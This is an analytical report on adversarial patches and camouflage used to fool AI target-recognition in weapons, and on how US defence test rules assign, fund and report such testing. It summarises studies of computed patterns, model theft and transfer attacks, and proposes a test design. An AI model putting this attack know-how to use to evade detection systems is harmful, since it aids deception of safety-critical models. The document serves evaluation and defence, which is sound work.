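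Two of RAND's other experiments tested ordinary tricks. One used a foot-wide corner reflector, a cheap, simple radar countermeasure that electronic warfare units have long used and that involves no calculation to fool a model. The researchers added simulated reflections to radar images of military vehicles and measured a detection model's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the right objects in the right places. The score fell from 57 to 32 when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but didn't change when they were placed at random in the scene. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56.

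The other experiment compared computed and ordinary interference directly, using a speaker-recognition system that identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. Noise computed to be too faint for a listener to notice cut this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the computed noise, which researchers had designed to fool transcription software rather than speaker-recognition software. Results for voices may also not carry over to recognising tanks.

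In a RAND study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that an enemy's ordinary methods are often cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly warns that academic attacks may fail in the field and that breaking into the computers around a model is often more practical. It relies partly on the RAND study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

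The RAND conclusion applies only partly to the example munition. The researchers said a useful patch might have to be the size of a football field because they were considering surveillance aircraft watching from as far as 250 kilometres away. The munition flies straight at its target, so it views the target from much closer. The researchers also left out decoys, so they didn't test whether a computed pattern can make a model detect a tank where there is none.

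### Computed patterns against ordinary sheets

In the digital tests for *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) trained a detector called YOLOv3 to find cars from above, computed patches to defeat it, and compared these with random patches in the same positions. The figures below are mean average precision, so a lower score means the patch worked better.

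| Position of the patches | No patch | Random patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56 | 20 | 6 |
| Three strips around the car | 56 | 27 | 7 |
| Two strips beside the car | 56 | 40 | 11 |

Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns rather than to covering the car. Their roof results don't fit this well, because a random patch there removed 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed patch. The claim is easier to defend for the strips beside the car, where random strips removed 17 points and computed ones removed 45. A likely reason is that a roof patch hides much of what the detector uses, whatever its pattern, while strips on the ground leave the car in view, so their effect depends more on the pattern.

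The computed patch has a larger advantage over the random one when measured by the detector's confidence score for each car. On the roof, it lowered that score by 73% on average, against 29% for the random patch. Whether this difference matters depends on the weapon's threshold. If a munition dives at a score of 0.5 or above, it would still attack a tank whose score fell from 0.9 to 0.64 with the random patch, but not one whose score fell to 0.24 with the computed patch.

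Woo and Lee then printed their patches on poster-sized paper and filmed three real cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. Confidence scores for cars with roof patches, as a share of a bare car's score, were 20% to 34% on a side street, and in a car park 21% in one shaded run and 75% in one sunny run. The strips around the car had lowered confidence the most in computer tests, but outdoors they did worse than the roof patches. These measurements again compare a patched car with a bare one, so part of the drop may come from the poster paper rather than the pattern printed on it.

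Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) ran a stricter test in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They used a simulated city, where they could set the camera's exact height and angle. They computed a decal two metres wide for the roof or cargo bed of a vehicle, using only colours that a particular printer had reproduced, and compared it with an ordinary design of the same size. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had found the vehicle before they added the decal.

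They tested detectors, which draw a box around a vehicle, and segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to it.

| Model | Type | Missed with ordinary decal | Missed with computed decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 17% | 77% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 0.1% | 13% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation | 33% | 43% |
| RetinaNet | Detector | 3.4% | 5.1% |
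| YOLOv8n | Detector | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The calculation added 60 percentage points against one model and less than half a point against another. Across all four detectors, and with an unrealistically wide range of colours, it never added more than 2.6 points. The 77% needs some caution because the researchers describe as anomalous the share of vehicles that DeepLabv3 found in the unaltered pictures. But the results vary so widely that neither "computed patterns work" nor "computed patterns add nothing" is true in general.

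Ordinary objects don't always help the enemy. In nearly every picture of a box truck, a plain grey square on the roof made SegFormer-B0 outline the truck more accurately. The truck's body has few features, and the square apparently gave the model something to recognise. An enemy crew that throws a random sheet over a vehicle could make it easier to find.

Several things could explain why the two groups' results for detectors look so different. Woo and Lee aimed their pattern at a single detector. Shrestha and colleagues made one decal that had to fool two models, suit many vehicles, survive printing and still resemble an ordinary design. In a smaller test, the last few of these requirements together cut the success rate against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%.

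Covering the whole vehicle gives the attacker more surface to alter. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that computed camouflage wrapped around a 1:18 scale model defeated 66% to 73% of detection attempts, depending on the type of detector, which was less than in simulation. Scale models are common in this work. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested camouflage printed on a 1:24 Audi against detectors trained on a general collection of photographs. A military detector trained on tanks might be easier or harder to fool, and tests on model cars can't show which.

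Some researchers are trying to make computed camouflage look like the ordinary kind. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns of irregular coloured cells, where the computer chooses only the cells' positions. People could not tell them from ordinary patterns of that type, yet they lowered detectors' confidence. *VFACamou* (2026) applies a similar idea to clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones. The Voronoi patterns exist only on a computer so far. If they work outdoors, observers on a test range or intelligence analysts studying photographs could not easily tell which tanks carried them.

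### Why laboratory results shrink

Distance matters because it determines how many pixels the pattern covers. In a simple camera, an object *L* metres long at a distance of *d* metres covers

*fL* / *d* pixels,

where *f* is the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera with an *f* of about 711, so their two-metre decal covered about 47 pixels at 30 metres and 24 at 60 metres. Against SegFormer-B0, seen from nearly overhead, it hid 69% of vehicles from heights of 19 to 30 metres but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. At 400 metres it would have covered fewer than four pixels, too few to carry any pattern. With a longer lens, and an *f* of 5,000, it would cover 25. RAND's limit of 100 feet therefore describes one camera and one size of patch, and a tester can't apply it to a weapon without doing this sum.

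The pattern becomes clearer as the munition dives closer. If the munition chooses its target from far away and then stops checking, the pattern may become clear too late to matter. If it keeps checking until the last second, a pattern it couldn't detect at first might make it break off. The same sheet could therefore fail against one version of the software and work against the next.

Camera angle had a similar effect. The decal hid 29% of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead and none when it was beyond 60 degrees. A munition that dives steeply has a view of a roof pattern almost as designed, while one that comes in low has a view of the side of the tank. A crew can cover the sides too, but a sheet folded around a turret no longer matches the flat design.

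It is less clear that weather helps the defender. Woo and Lee added simulated snow, rain, fog and changes of light to their pictures, which weakened the detector more than the attack. The detector's score fell from 56 to 34 with no patch, but rose only from 6 to 7 with the computed roof patch. Real fog between a camera and a printed patch may have a different effect from simulated fog.

Much of the loss comes from requiring one pattern to work everywhere. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, and these hid the vehicle every time. A single printable decal for the whole fleet hid it in 42% of the same pictures. Laboratory demonstrations on one picture at a time therefore overstate how well a mass-produced decal would work for an army. The loss would be smaller for a parked launcher that the enemy expects drones to approach from one direction, which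 is closer to the single-picture case.

Attackers may also have to guess how the model works. In a digital experiment, RAND researchers trained a small model to sort tiny pictures into ten categories with 73% accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%, and one without the training data or the design still cut it to 18%. Guessing would score 10%, so both attacks made the model nearly useless, and the test could show little benefit from keeping the model secret. The attacker could also change every pixel, which a tank crew cannot do.

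Shrestha and colleagues' results are closer to field conditions, but they are mixed. Against one segmentation model, a decal computed from that model beat an ordinary decal by 15 points, and one computed from other models beat it by about 5. However, the study's most successful attack, against DeepLabv3, used a decal that was not computed for that model. Keeping a model secret lowers the risk on average, but a particular program's model could still be vulnerable.

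RAND also tested something like holding back a second model for wartime, by splitting the training data three ways and training a separate model on each part. Each was weaker than a single model trained on all the data, and scored 10% to 12% under the same attack, compared with 18% for the single model. Holding models back makes sense only if the program has plenty of data or good reason to fear a theft.

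Extra sensors help the defender most when they are of different types. A printed sheet over a tank doesn't fool a radar, so a system that combines camera, radar and radio intercepts is much harder to deceive. But RAND's researchers warned against settling disagreements between sensors by majority vote. They pointed to the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to identify her. The example munition has only its camera, so it lacks this protection.

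Physical tests on a small scale can't yet say how large the overall loss is. Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal, stuck it on two die-cast vehicles and photographed each with and without it. In the 21 pairs within the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. With no successes in *n* trials, the highest true success rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

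1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which for 21 trials is 13%. The simulation had predicted 12%, so the result neither confirms the prediction nor refutes it. The decal worked once, in a pair photographed from closer than the simulated range. The researchers say that no one should treat these figures as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

### Tyres, stripes and a cardboard box

Soldiers have also tried ordinary methods. Satellite pictures from August 2023 show Russian bombers at Engels air base with car tyres laid across their wings. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a Washington think tank's discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" the aircraft, according to Business Insider. The Defense Post (2024) also reported the remark.

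*Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, published by the defence news site The War Zone, presented this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. In the quoted remarks, Moore only offered a "classic unclassified example" of how computer vision fails, and she gave no count of missiles that missed. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that Russia hasn't explained the tyres. Some observers thought they were shields.

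There is some circumstantial evidence that Russia wanted the tyres to confuse missiles. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reports that they appeared soon after Ukraine first used a Neptune missile against a target on land, although drones had been attacking the base for some time. Russia had also repainted parts of its Black Sea warships when Ukraine received another missile that recognises targets by their shape. But some of these missiles compare sensor images with a stored picture, an older method that doesn't need a trained model. Testers might not learn much about the munition even from proof that the tyres worked.

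A newer case involves trained models more clearly. Some Russian supply vehicles appeared in bold stripes as Ukraine used AI-assisted drones against them, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the lab said the paint makes a vehicle look unlike the pictures the model learned from. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because engineers could retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. RAND's reflector experiment supports his point about retraining. He didn't say how many drones the stripes had turned away.

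Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA's Squad X program had built a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to give it training data. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said the system detected none of the eight.

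This is one official's recollection, and there is no published record of the system's settings or of how often it detected people who simply walked up to it. By the formula used for the toy vehicles, the system could still have a detection rate of up to 31% if eight independent attempts all succeeded, and Marines who move in pairs don't make independent attempts. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test didn't show what AI could do by 2023.

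The story is still useful because the Marines used the kind of access that soldiers could really have. After six days with the system, they could guess what it would recognize without seeing any of its internal numbers. Test planners seldom give a crew that opportunity. If a squad with a box can defeat a model, a test that uses only issued camouflage nets will be too easy, even if the test never needs a computed pattern.

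The three cases differ in how much of the story rests on a record.

| Case | What is documented | What is inference or anecdote |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Satellite pictures; Moore's remark about computer vision | Russia's purpose; any effect on a missile |
| Striped Russian vehicles | Sightings of the paint | How many drones it misled |
| Marines and the DARPA system | Root's account in Scharre's book | The detection rate; the system's condition on the day |

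### An experiment that would settle the point

A decisive experiment would use the munition's own camera and model, real tanks and several rival disguises. It would need at least six conditions:

1. an uncovered tank;
2. a tank under an issued camouflage net;
3. a tank under a printed sheet made by cutting the computed pattern into squares and shuffling them, so that the colours and the size stay the same;
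4. a tank that its own crew has disguised, after a few days of watching the munition work and with cheap materials;
5. a tank under a pattern computed from an imitation of the model;
6. a tank under a pattern computed from the real model.

Comparing the shuffled sheet with the pattern computed from the real model shows how much the calculation adds, and comparing the two computed patterns shows how much an attacker gains by stealing the model. If the crew's own disguise works as well as either computed pattern, the test agency should fund soldiers who are good at devising disguises before it hires mathematicians. A smaller trial could cover the decoys that RAND left out by comparing an inflatable tank with a flat sheet computed so that the model identifies it as a tank.

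The smaller the difference that matters, the more attacks testers need to run. In the earlier invented example, the munition hit six tanks in ten under nets and four in ten under patterns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, testers would need roughly 95 independent attacks under each condition, most of which could be captive-carry flights. Detecting a difference as small as the 2.6 points that Shrestha and colleagues found for detectors would take more than 1,000 attacks per condition, and commanders would not notice a difference that small.

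A platoon leader would notice the difference between nets and engineered patterns. To destroy a company of 14 tanks, the platoon would need about 24 munitions if the tanks were under nets and 35 if they were under the patterns. If sheets with the pattern shuffled also held the munition to four hits in ten, the extra 11 munitions would be due to the sheets' garish appearance rather than the engineering, and anyone with a printer could run the test.

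Testers would have to vary the height, angle and light, and use several tanks and several versions of each sheet. Shrestha and colleagues had three vehicles for their final tests, and they warn that this makes their uncertainty ranges wide.

One research team's first attack on a model worked no better than an ordinary decal, which suggested that the model's design made it immune. But the team's method was at fault, and after they corrected it, the engineered decal beat the ordinary one by 5.6 points. A test agency with a mediocre specialist could make the same mistake and report that the munition was safe. The specialist should therefore have to show in the laboratory that the pattern fools the model in close, clear pictures before anyone prints it for the range.

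One experiment wouldn't answer the question for every weapon, because the same decal added 60 points against one model and almost nothing against another. Bench tests of each new model could include the shuffled pattern, and the program would then need to test computed patterns on the range only when they clearly beat the shuffled one.

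## How the label decides who tests, who pays and what is reported

Even a bench test of a printed pattern needs a tester, funding and a place in a report. A program settles these early, in its test master plan, which DoD describes as an agreement between the program manager and the testers on the focus and scope of testing. The plan has separate measures for effectiveness, survivability and lethality. If the example munition's planners list printed patterns among the cyber threats, they will call in a red team and record what it broke into. If they list the patterns among enemy countermeasures, they will put the same sheets over tanks at a range, and the testers will count munitions.

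### Which teams the rules provide

The Department of Defense requires operational test agencies to use a cyber red team to play the enemy in computer networks. The team must comply with Instruction 8585.01, which the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer issued in January 2024. Edwards (2024) reported in *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* that the instruction defines such a team as a multidisciplinary group with authority to imitate an enemy's attacks on a specific mission or capability and show the effect on operations. The instruction also sets out how officials check the team's skills and weigh the risks of its work. A red team may test new purchases, look for weaknesses in operations, or act as the enemy in cyberspace.

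The National Security Agency must certify any red team that works on the department's networks. For jamming and other threats in the electromagnetic spectrum, the program manager must obtain teams that one of the military services has certified.

The survivability manual has no equivalent rule for AI. The closest provision is its list of experts for the working group that plans live fire tests, which includes people who know about "AI-based threats". That phrase more likely means threats that use AI, so a program could choose a specialist in enemy drones. The group can also set up sub-groups, and the manual's examples cover cyber, spectrum, kinetic, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not AI. An expert in attacks on AI could recommend testing with a printed pattern, but would only be helping to plan, and the rules don't provide a team to carry out the attack at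 the range.

A red team on a live network can do real damage, and a jammer can cut off satellite navigation for airliners, so both need permission as well as skill. A printed pattern endangers nobody, but skill matters just as much, because a clumsy attack can make a weak model look strong. Without some form of certification, a test agency that knows little about machine learning can't easily tell a good pattern designer from a poor one.

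Supporters of the cyber position can point to the word "multidisciplinary" in the definition, which allows a red team to recruit people who attack models. That would be quicker than creating a new kind of team. A Navy red team, described in OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), suggests how this might work. The Navy's operational test force set it up after an order in 2019. Contractors supply most of its members, so the test force could add a skill by changing a contract. The test force already brings in outside organisations for unusual work, such as radio attacks, attacks on a ship's machinery, and tests of equipment that links networks of different classification. Attacks on models aren't among the handbook's examples, but the list isn't exhaustive.

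The Navy team can also only work on site until the test force builds and accredits the infrastructure for remote attacks. Until then, another certified red team has to carry out the remote attacks. If an enemy would steal the munition's model over the internet, one team would imitate the theft and another would visit the unit that fires the munition. Someone would still have to pass the stolen file between them and on to a pattern designer.

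### Who pays

The Department of Defense makes the head of each military department or agency responsible for funding operational and live fire tests. The head can fund them through acquisition executives, program managers, live fire organisations or operational test agencies, so the parent instruction doesn't specify whose budget pays for a printed sheet.

Under the Navy's much more specific cyber rule, the program office pays for running and reporting on the cyber test, in line with the master plan. The money must reach a Navy logistics centre in Norfolk, Virginia, at least 45 days before the test starts. If it arrives late, OPTEVFOR may cancel the test because it can't cover its contractors' travel. The program office also pays for the system experts who help the testers during the cooperative assessment.

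This makes it clear who pays for a cyber test, but the payer has a reason to keep the cost down. The handbook lets testers set the scope anywhere from a limited risk assessment to a full evaluation, and they may consider resource constraints when they do. A program manager who has budgeted for a network team has no obvious reason to add a machine learning specialist, a printer, several tanks and a week of flights.

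The program manager must make sure that the resources for live fire and spectrum tests exist, including ranges suited to each category of threat, certified teams, equipment that testers can destroy, and the time and money to repair faults and test again. The survivability manual doesn't specify which account the money comes from. Congress decided in 2002 that the department's major shared ranges should charge the department's own programs no more than the direct cost of a test, while the services cover the overheads. A program that tests a patterned tank at an existing range therefore pays only for the extra work. This helps less when the range lacks equipment the test needs, such as equipment for stealing a model and flying against the resulting pattern in one event.

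One advantage of the cyber label is that it brings a requirement to fund repeat tests. According to ExecutiveGov, the February 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing directs the department's organisations to plan, fund, conduct and report these tests from early research through updates to fielded systems. A munition whose model changes every month needs test funding long after the first production order. If the program classes printed patterns as a countermeasure instead, it will have to find that funding elsewhere, and the master plan is the natural place to reserve it.

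### Which systems each label reaches

Congress wrote the live fire law, section 4172 of Title 10, for vehicles, weapon platforms, munitions and missiles. The example munition fits the law if its program is large enough. Software that recommends targets to a staff officer fits it poorly, because the software has no crew to protect and no warhead.

The department's own rules go further. The survivability manual covers everything bought through the acquisition system, and the parent instruction contains procedures for software, business systems and services. Department policy therefore puts decision software with AI in it under live fire testing. But a later Secretary could narrow the policy without asking Congress, and many of the requirements apply only "as applicable". A program office could reasonably argue that lethality doesn't apply to a planning aid. It would be harder to argue that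 survivability doesn't apply, since a planning aid corrupted by an attack has failed to withstand it.

The Director puts some systems on the oversight list for operational and live fire oversight, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering adds others for developmental oversight. Test organisations must submit their plans for a listed system at least 30 days before an operational or live fire test. The Director's staff can approve component tests, but the Director's office itself has to approve tests of the complete system. An unlisted system gets no such review, so it is mainly up to the service's own test agency to check whether anyone has tried a printed pattern against it.

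Programs have used the list before as an excuse to avoid cyber tests. Sarah Standard (2021), in slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association, collected excuses that operational test agencies had heard. The first was that the Director's cyber memorandum only made recommendations to programs under oversight, so other programs could ignore it. Some programs said that their cybersecurity was "inherited" from another system. Others said that they had tested enough because they already had an authority to operate, the formal permission to switch a system on. The December 2024 manuals answer the first excuse by applying to listed and unlisted programs alike. The others could easily return in a new form, such as a claim that a program's model came from a supplier who had already tested it.

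Cyber testing covers the most programs. In the Navy, every acquisition program that receives, processes, transmits, stores or displays digital data needs operational cyber testing, so both the example munition and the planning aid need it. But testers may consider skipping an application if it runs in an environment they have already tested and opens no new route for an attacker. A planning aid installed on a ship's existing network could meet both conditions. The testers would then look mainly at how the program protects its critical information and parts, and might never try to mislead the model.

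A similar gap appears when a model is retrained. OPTEVFOR tells testers to ask whether the program has repaired earlier faults, whether changes have opened new attack paths, and whether new cyber threats have appeared. If all the answers are no, a system that has already had a cyber test may not need another. The answers could all be no for a retrained model loaded from the same laptop, even though it might miss tanks that the old one found. A careful officer could justify a new test by citing another passage, where OPTEVFOR tells testers to consider software changes and gives an upgrade from Windows 10 to Windows 11 as an example. A new model changes the munition's behaviour at least as much.

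Electronic warfare testing covers systems that depend on the electromagnetic spectrum to function. The Department of Defense defines the spectrum as all radiant electromagnetic energy, so a literal reading includes a munition with a camera but not a planning aid on a wired server. The scope of a separate AI test would depend on its founding document, and nobody has issued one.

### What testers have to write down

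The survivability manual has a table of items for test reports. It has entries for cyber and spectrum threats and for lethality, but none for AI. These are the items that matter most for the example munition:

| Label | About the attack | About the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat | Tools and commands used; access gained; severity score; settings and root causes that let the attack succeed | Who noticed and how; time to respond and recover |
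| Spectrum threat | Jam-to-signal ratio; time the attack takes to have an effect | Time to switch on the right protection; how well that protection works |
| Lethality | Enemy's awareness, signature management and defences | Number and type of weapons needed; damage to anything nearby |

The jam-to-signal ratio compares the power of the jamming with the power of the wanted signal at the receiver. It works well for the false navigation signal but not for a printed sheet, so the tester would have to leave it blank or invent a substitute, such as the share of the tank that the sheet covers. The severity score is just as awkward to apply to the sheet. The lethality items fit the sheet without adjustment, because the sheet is a form of "signature management".

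For every category of threat, testers must also report how the system performs during and after the attack, and how that affects its effectiveness and suitability. If planners list printed patterns as a threat, the report must include the system's hit rate when the patterns are in use. This requirement is the strongest protection in the reporting rules, and it applies whether the attack is labelled cyber or electronic warfare.

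Only the spectrum items require testers to evaluate how well a service can reprogram its equipment with new information about enemy signals and distribute the update. For the munition, that would mean measuring how long engineers take to collect pictures of a new pattern, retrain the model and get it to the troops. The Navy's cyber method divides survivability into preventing, mitigating, recovering from and adapting to attacks, which seems to make the same measurement relevant. However, the test force doesn't expect the adapting part to affect how it runs tests.

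The label also changes who receives the results. Testers must put cyber findings into the program's security assessment, its risk assessment and its plan for correcting weaknesses, and the program manager passes the data to the officials who decide whether the system may operate. A finding about a countermeasure instead goes into the evaluation of lethality and the operational test agency's consolidated report.

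In the Navy, cyber results also get their own verdict, alongside effectiveness and suitability. If printed patterns counted as a cyber threat, the munition could therefore be rated effective but not cyber survivable. An admiral who read both verdicts would know to ask about the problem, which the word "effective" alone would not reveal. A system rated "Not Cyber Survivable" keeps that rating if nothing relevant changes before the next test, and checking a single repair isn't enough to remove it.

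Congress usually learns about a major weapon from the Director. In DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, written in early 2025, acting Director Raymond O'Toole said he had signed the long-delayed report on the F-35 fighter's operational test a year earlier and shared the results with the department's leaders and members of the defence committees. The report informed the decision on full-rate production in a program he valued at $2 trillion. Congress has also long required a report on live fire results. Either report could include a weapon's hit rate when printed patterns are used to fool its AI, but the survivability manual's table has no heading that would prompt a writer to include it.

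### Who is left to read it

O'Toole had already reported growing difficulty in recruiting and keeping people with software skills, whom companies such as Google and Amazon also want, and he thought the test workforce could not realistically keep growing to match the work. That May, Hegseth's order cut the Director's office by about half, and GAO later found that the remaining staff had too much to do.

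The shortage makes the label more important, because an overworked reviewer relies on familiar forms. A cyber report has severity scores, standard names for weaknesses and a decade of earlier reports to compare it with. DOT&E had also joined a program to train the next generation of cyber testers, whereas O'Toole called the AI manual an "initial starting point" for developing good practice. A reviewer with a stack of plans and 30 days to review them may not think to ask whether the testers designed their pattern from the real model or from an imitation, and the form has no box for that question.

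O'Toole hoped that language models, used with templates, could speed up the office's analysis and writing. That would help most with results that already come in a standard format. Results on printed patterns would first need a template, written by someone who understands those results well enough to decide what to include. He also warned that dedicated operational tests alone are inadequate for the complexity of software and AI. If he is right, the office will have to judge evidence from many smaller events, such as bench tests and exercises, and a reduced staff will have more to read.

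### How an average can hide an attack

A report can include an attack and still hide its effect. Suppose that a new version of the example munition hits the right target 80% of the time when nobody interferes and 30% of the time under attack. These invented figures replace the earlier ones. The requirement is 70%. If the enemy attacks a share *a* of the engagements, the average hit rate in per cent is

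80(1 − *a*) + 30*a* = 80 − 50*a*.

| Share of engagements under attack | Average hit rate | Meets the 70% requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Yes |
| One in ten | 75% | Yes |
| One in five | 70% | Just |
| Three in ten | 65% | No |
| All | 30% | No |

If the enemy attacks one engagement in ten, the munition's average score passes with five points to spare. If the report gives the result under attack separately, that result is 40 points below the requirement. The average fails only when the enemy attacks more than one engagement in five, so a verdict based on it depends on a guess about how often the enemy will attack, which might appear in a footnote.

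The result also depends on whether "one in ten" refers to shots or to tanks. Suppose the enemy covers one tank in ten, and crews fire at each tank until they hit it. For 1,000 tanks, the 900 uncovered ones take 1,125 munitions on average (900 ÷ 0.8) and the 100 covered ones take 333 (100 ÷ 0.3), nearly a quarter of the total. The crews fire 1,458 munitions to get 1,000 hits, a hit rate of 69%, so the munition fails the test. A supply officer using the 75% average would order about 1,333 and run out.

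No single platoon is likely to experience the average hit rate of 75%, because an enemy battalion that has patterned sheets will probably put them on all its tanks. If each shot is independent, a platoon that has 20 munitions and needs 14 hits has a 91% chance of succeeding at the 80% hit rate against tanks without the sheets. At the 30% hit rate against tanks with them, its chance is about one in 3,800. The average hit rate would give it a 79% chance. If one platoon in ten meets the sheets, that platoon will almost certainly fail, and each of the other nine will probably succeed.

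Averaging also affects how testers plan. If they copy the expected mix, a test of 20 shots will include two under attack. A munition that hit only 30% of the time under attack would still hit with both shots 9% of the time, and one that hit 70% of the time would miss with both equally often. The testers would learn very little about the effect of the attack and could report only the average. Good planners would give the attacked condition far more than its share of the shots, then weight the results afterwards if someone needs a single figure.

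An average is useful to an official deciding how many munitions to buy for a whole war, provided she weights each case by its number of tanks. It is a poor guide to what a platoon leader should expect, and a poor pass mark. Department of Defense rules already provide a remedy, because the team that plans the tests must look for weak or missing requirements and report whether testers can measure them with statistical confidence. For the munition, the team could propose a separate minimum under attack, say 50%, and describe the attacker. The contractor would then know during design that any model that fails against a printed sheet won't pass.

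The label affects how likely a program is to average results with and without the patterns. If the program treats patterns as one of many combat conditions in an effectiveness test, along with dusk and rain, averaging across all of them seems natural. If it treats them as a threat to survivability, it has to report performance during the attack, but the 70% requirement may not apply to that figure. The most useful report would give the figure required by the survivability rules and compare it with a pass mark from the program's own requirements.

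### One pattern, five reports

Suppose a team steals the munition's model from the contractor, computes a pattern from it and tests the pattern on a range, with the results above. The same events would be written up in a different document under each label. The details below are invented.

The cyber report would concentrate on the theft. It would record that the red team used a stolen password, reached the contractor's model store in four hours and copied the file, and that the contractor noticed nine days later. It would give the server's flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. It would list the fall in hit rate from 80% to 30% as the effect on the mission, if anyone had budgeted for the range. The contractor would then repair the server, the testers would confirm the repair and the program would close the entry. But an enemy who had taken the file would still have it, and the pattern would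 still work against every munition carrying that model.

Electronic warfare testers would produce charts showing that the munition loses the tank at distances between 300 and 900 metres around midday, finds it again closer in, and does better at dusk. They might also estimate that the service needs 12 days to retrain and distribute the model. Engineers would find this the most helpful of the reports, and a crew could use it to choose a time and direction of attack. But a commander couldn't learn from it whether his platoon could stop a company of tanks.

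The main result in a lethality report would be the average number of munitions needed for each hit, which was 1.25 against uncovered tanks and 3.3 against patterned ones. The testers would list the sheet with camouflage nets and inflatable decoys. They would also report that the munition twice flew past a patterned tank and struck a tractor, because they have to cover damage to anything nearby. The theft would get a sentence at most, and a reader might conclude that an enemy would need only a printer to achieve the same result.

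The rules allow the operational test agency to report either that the munition is "effective", with an average of 75%, or that it is effective except against an enemy who uses patterned sheets. The second version resembles the Pentagon's wording on missile defence, which limits its claim to simple countermeasures, and it would tell the platoon leader what he needs to know in one line. It would be more convincing if the crew's observations supported it, for example if they noticed after three misses that something was wrong and switched to another weapon.

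An AI red team would compare the pattern made using the stolen model with one made using an imitation, and record what each cost and how long it took. It would probably explain which features of the picture misled the model and whether the pattern still worked after retraining. DARPA's SABER program has a formula for scoring such results, but the Pentagon's reporting table has no line for the score. The operational test agency might attach the whole report as an annex, with the 30% figure on page 40.
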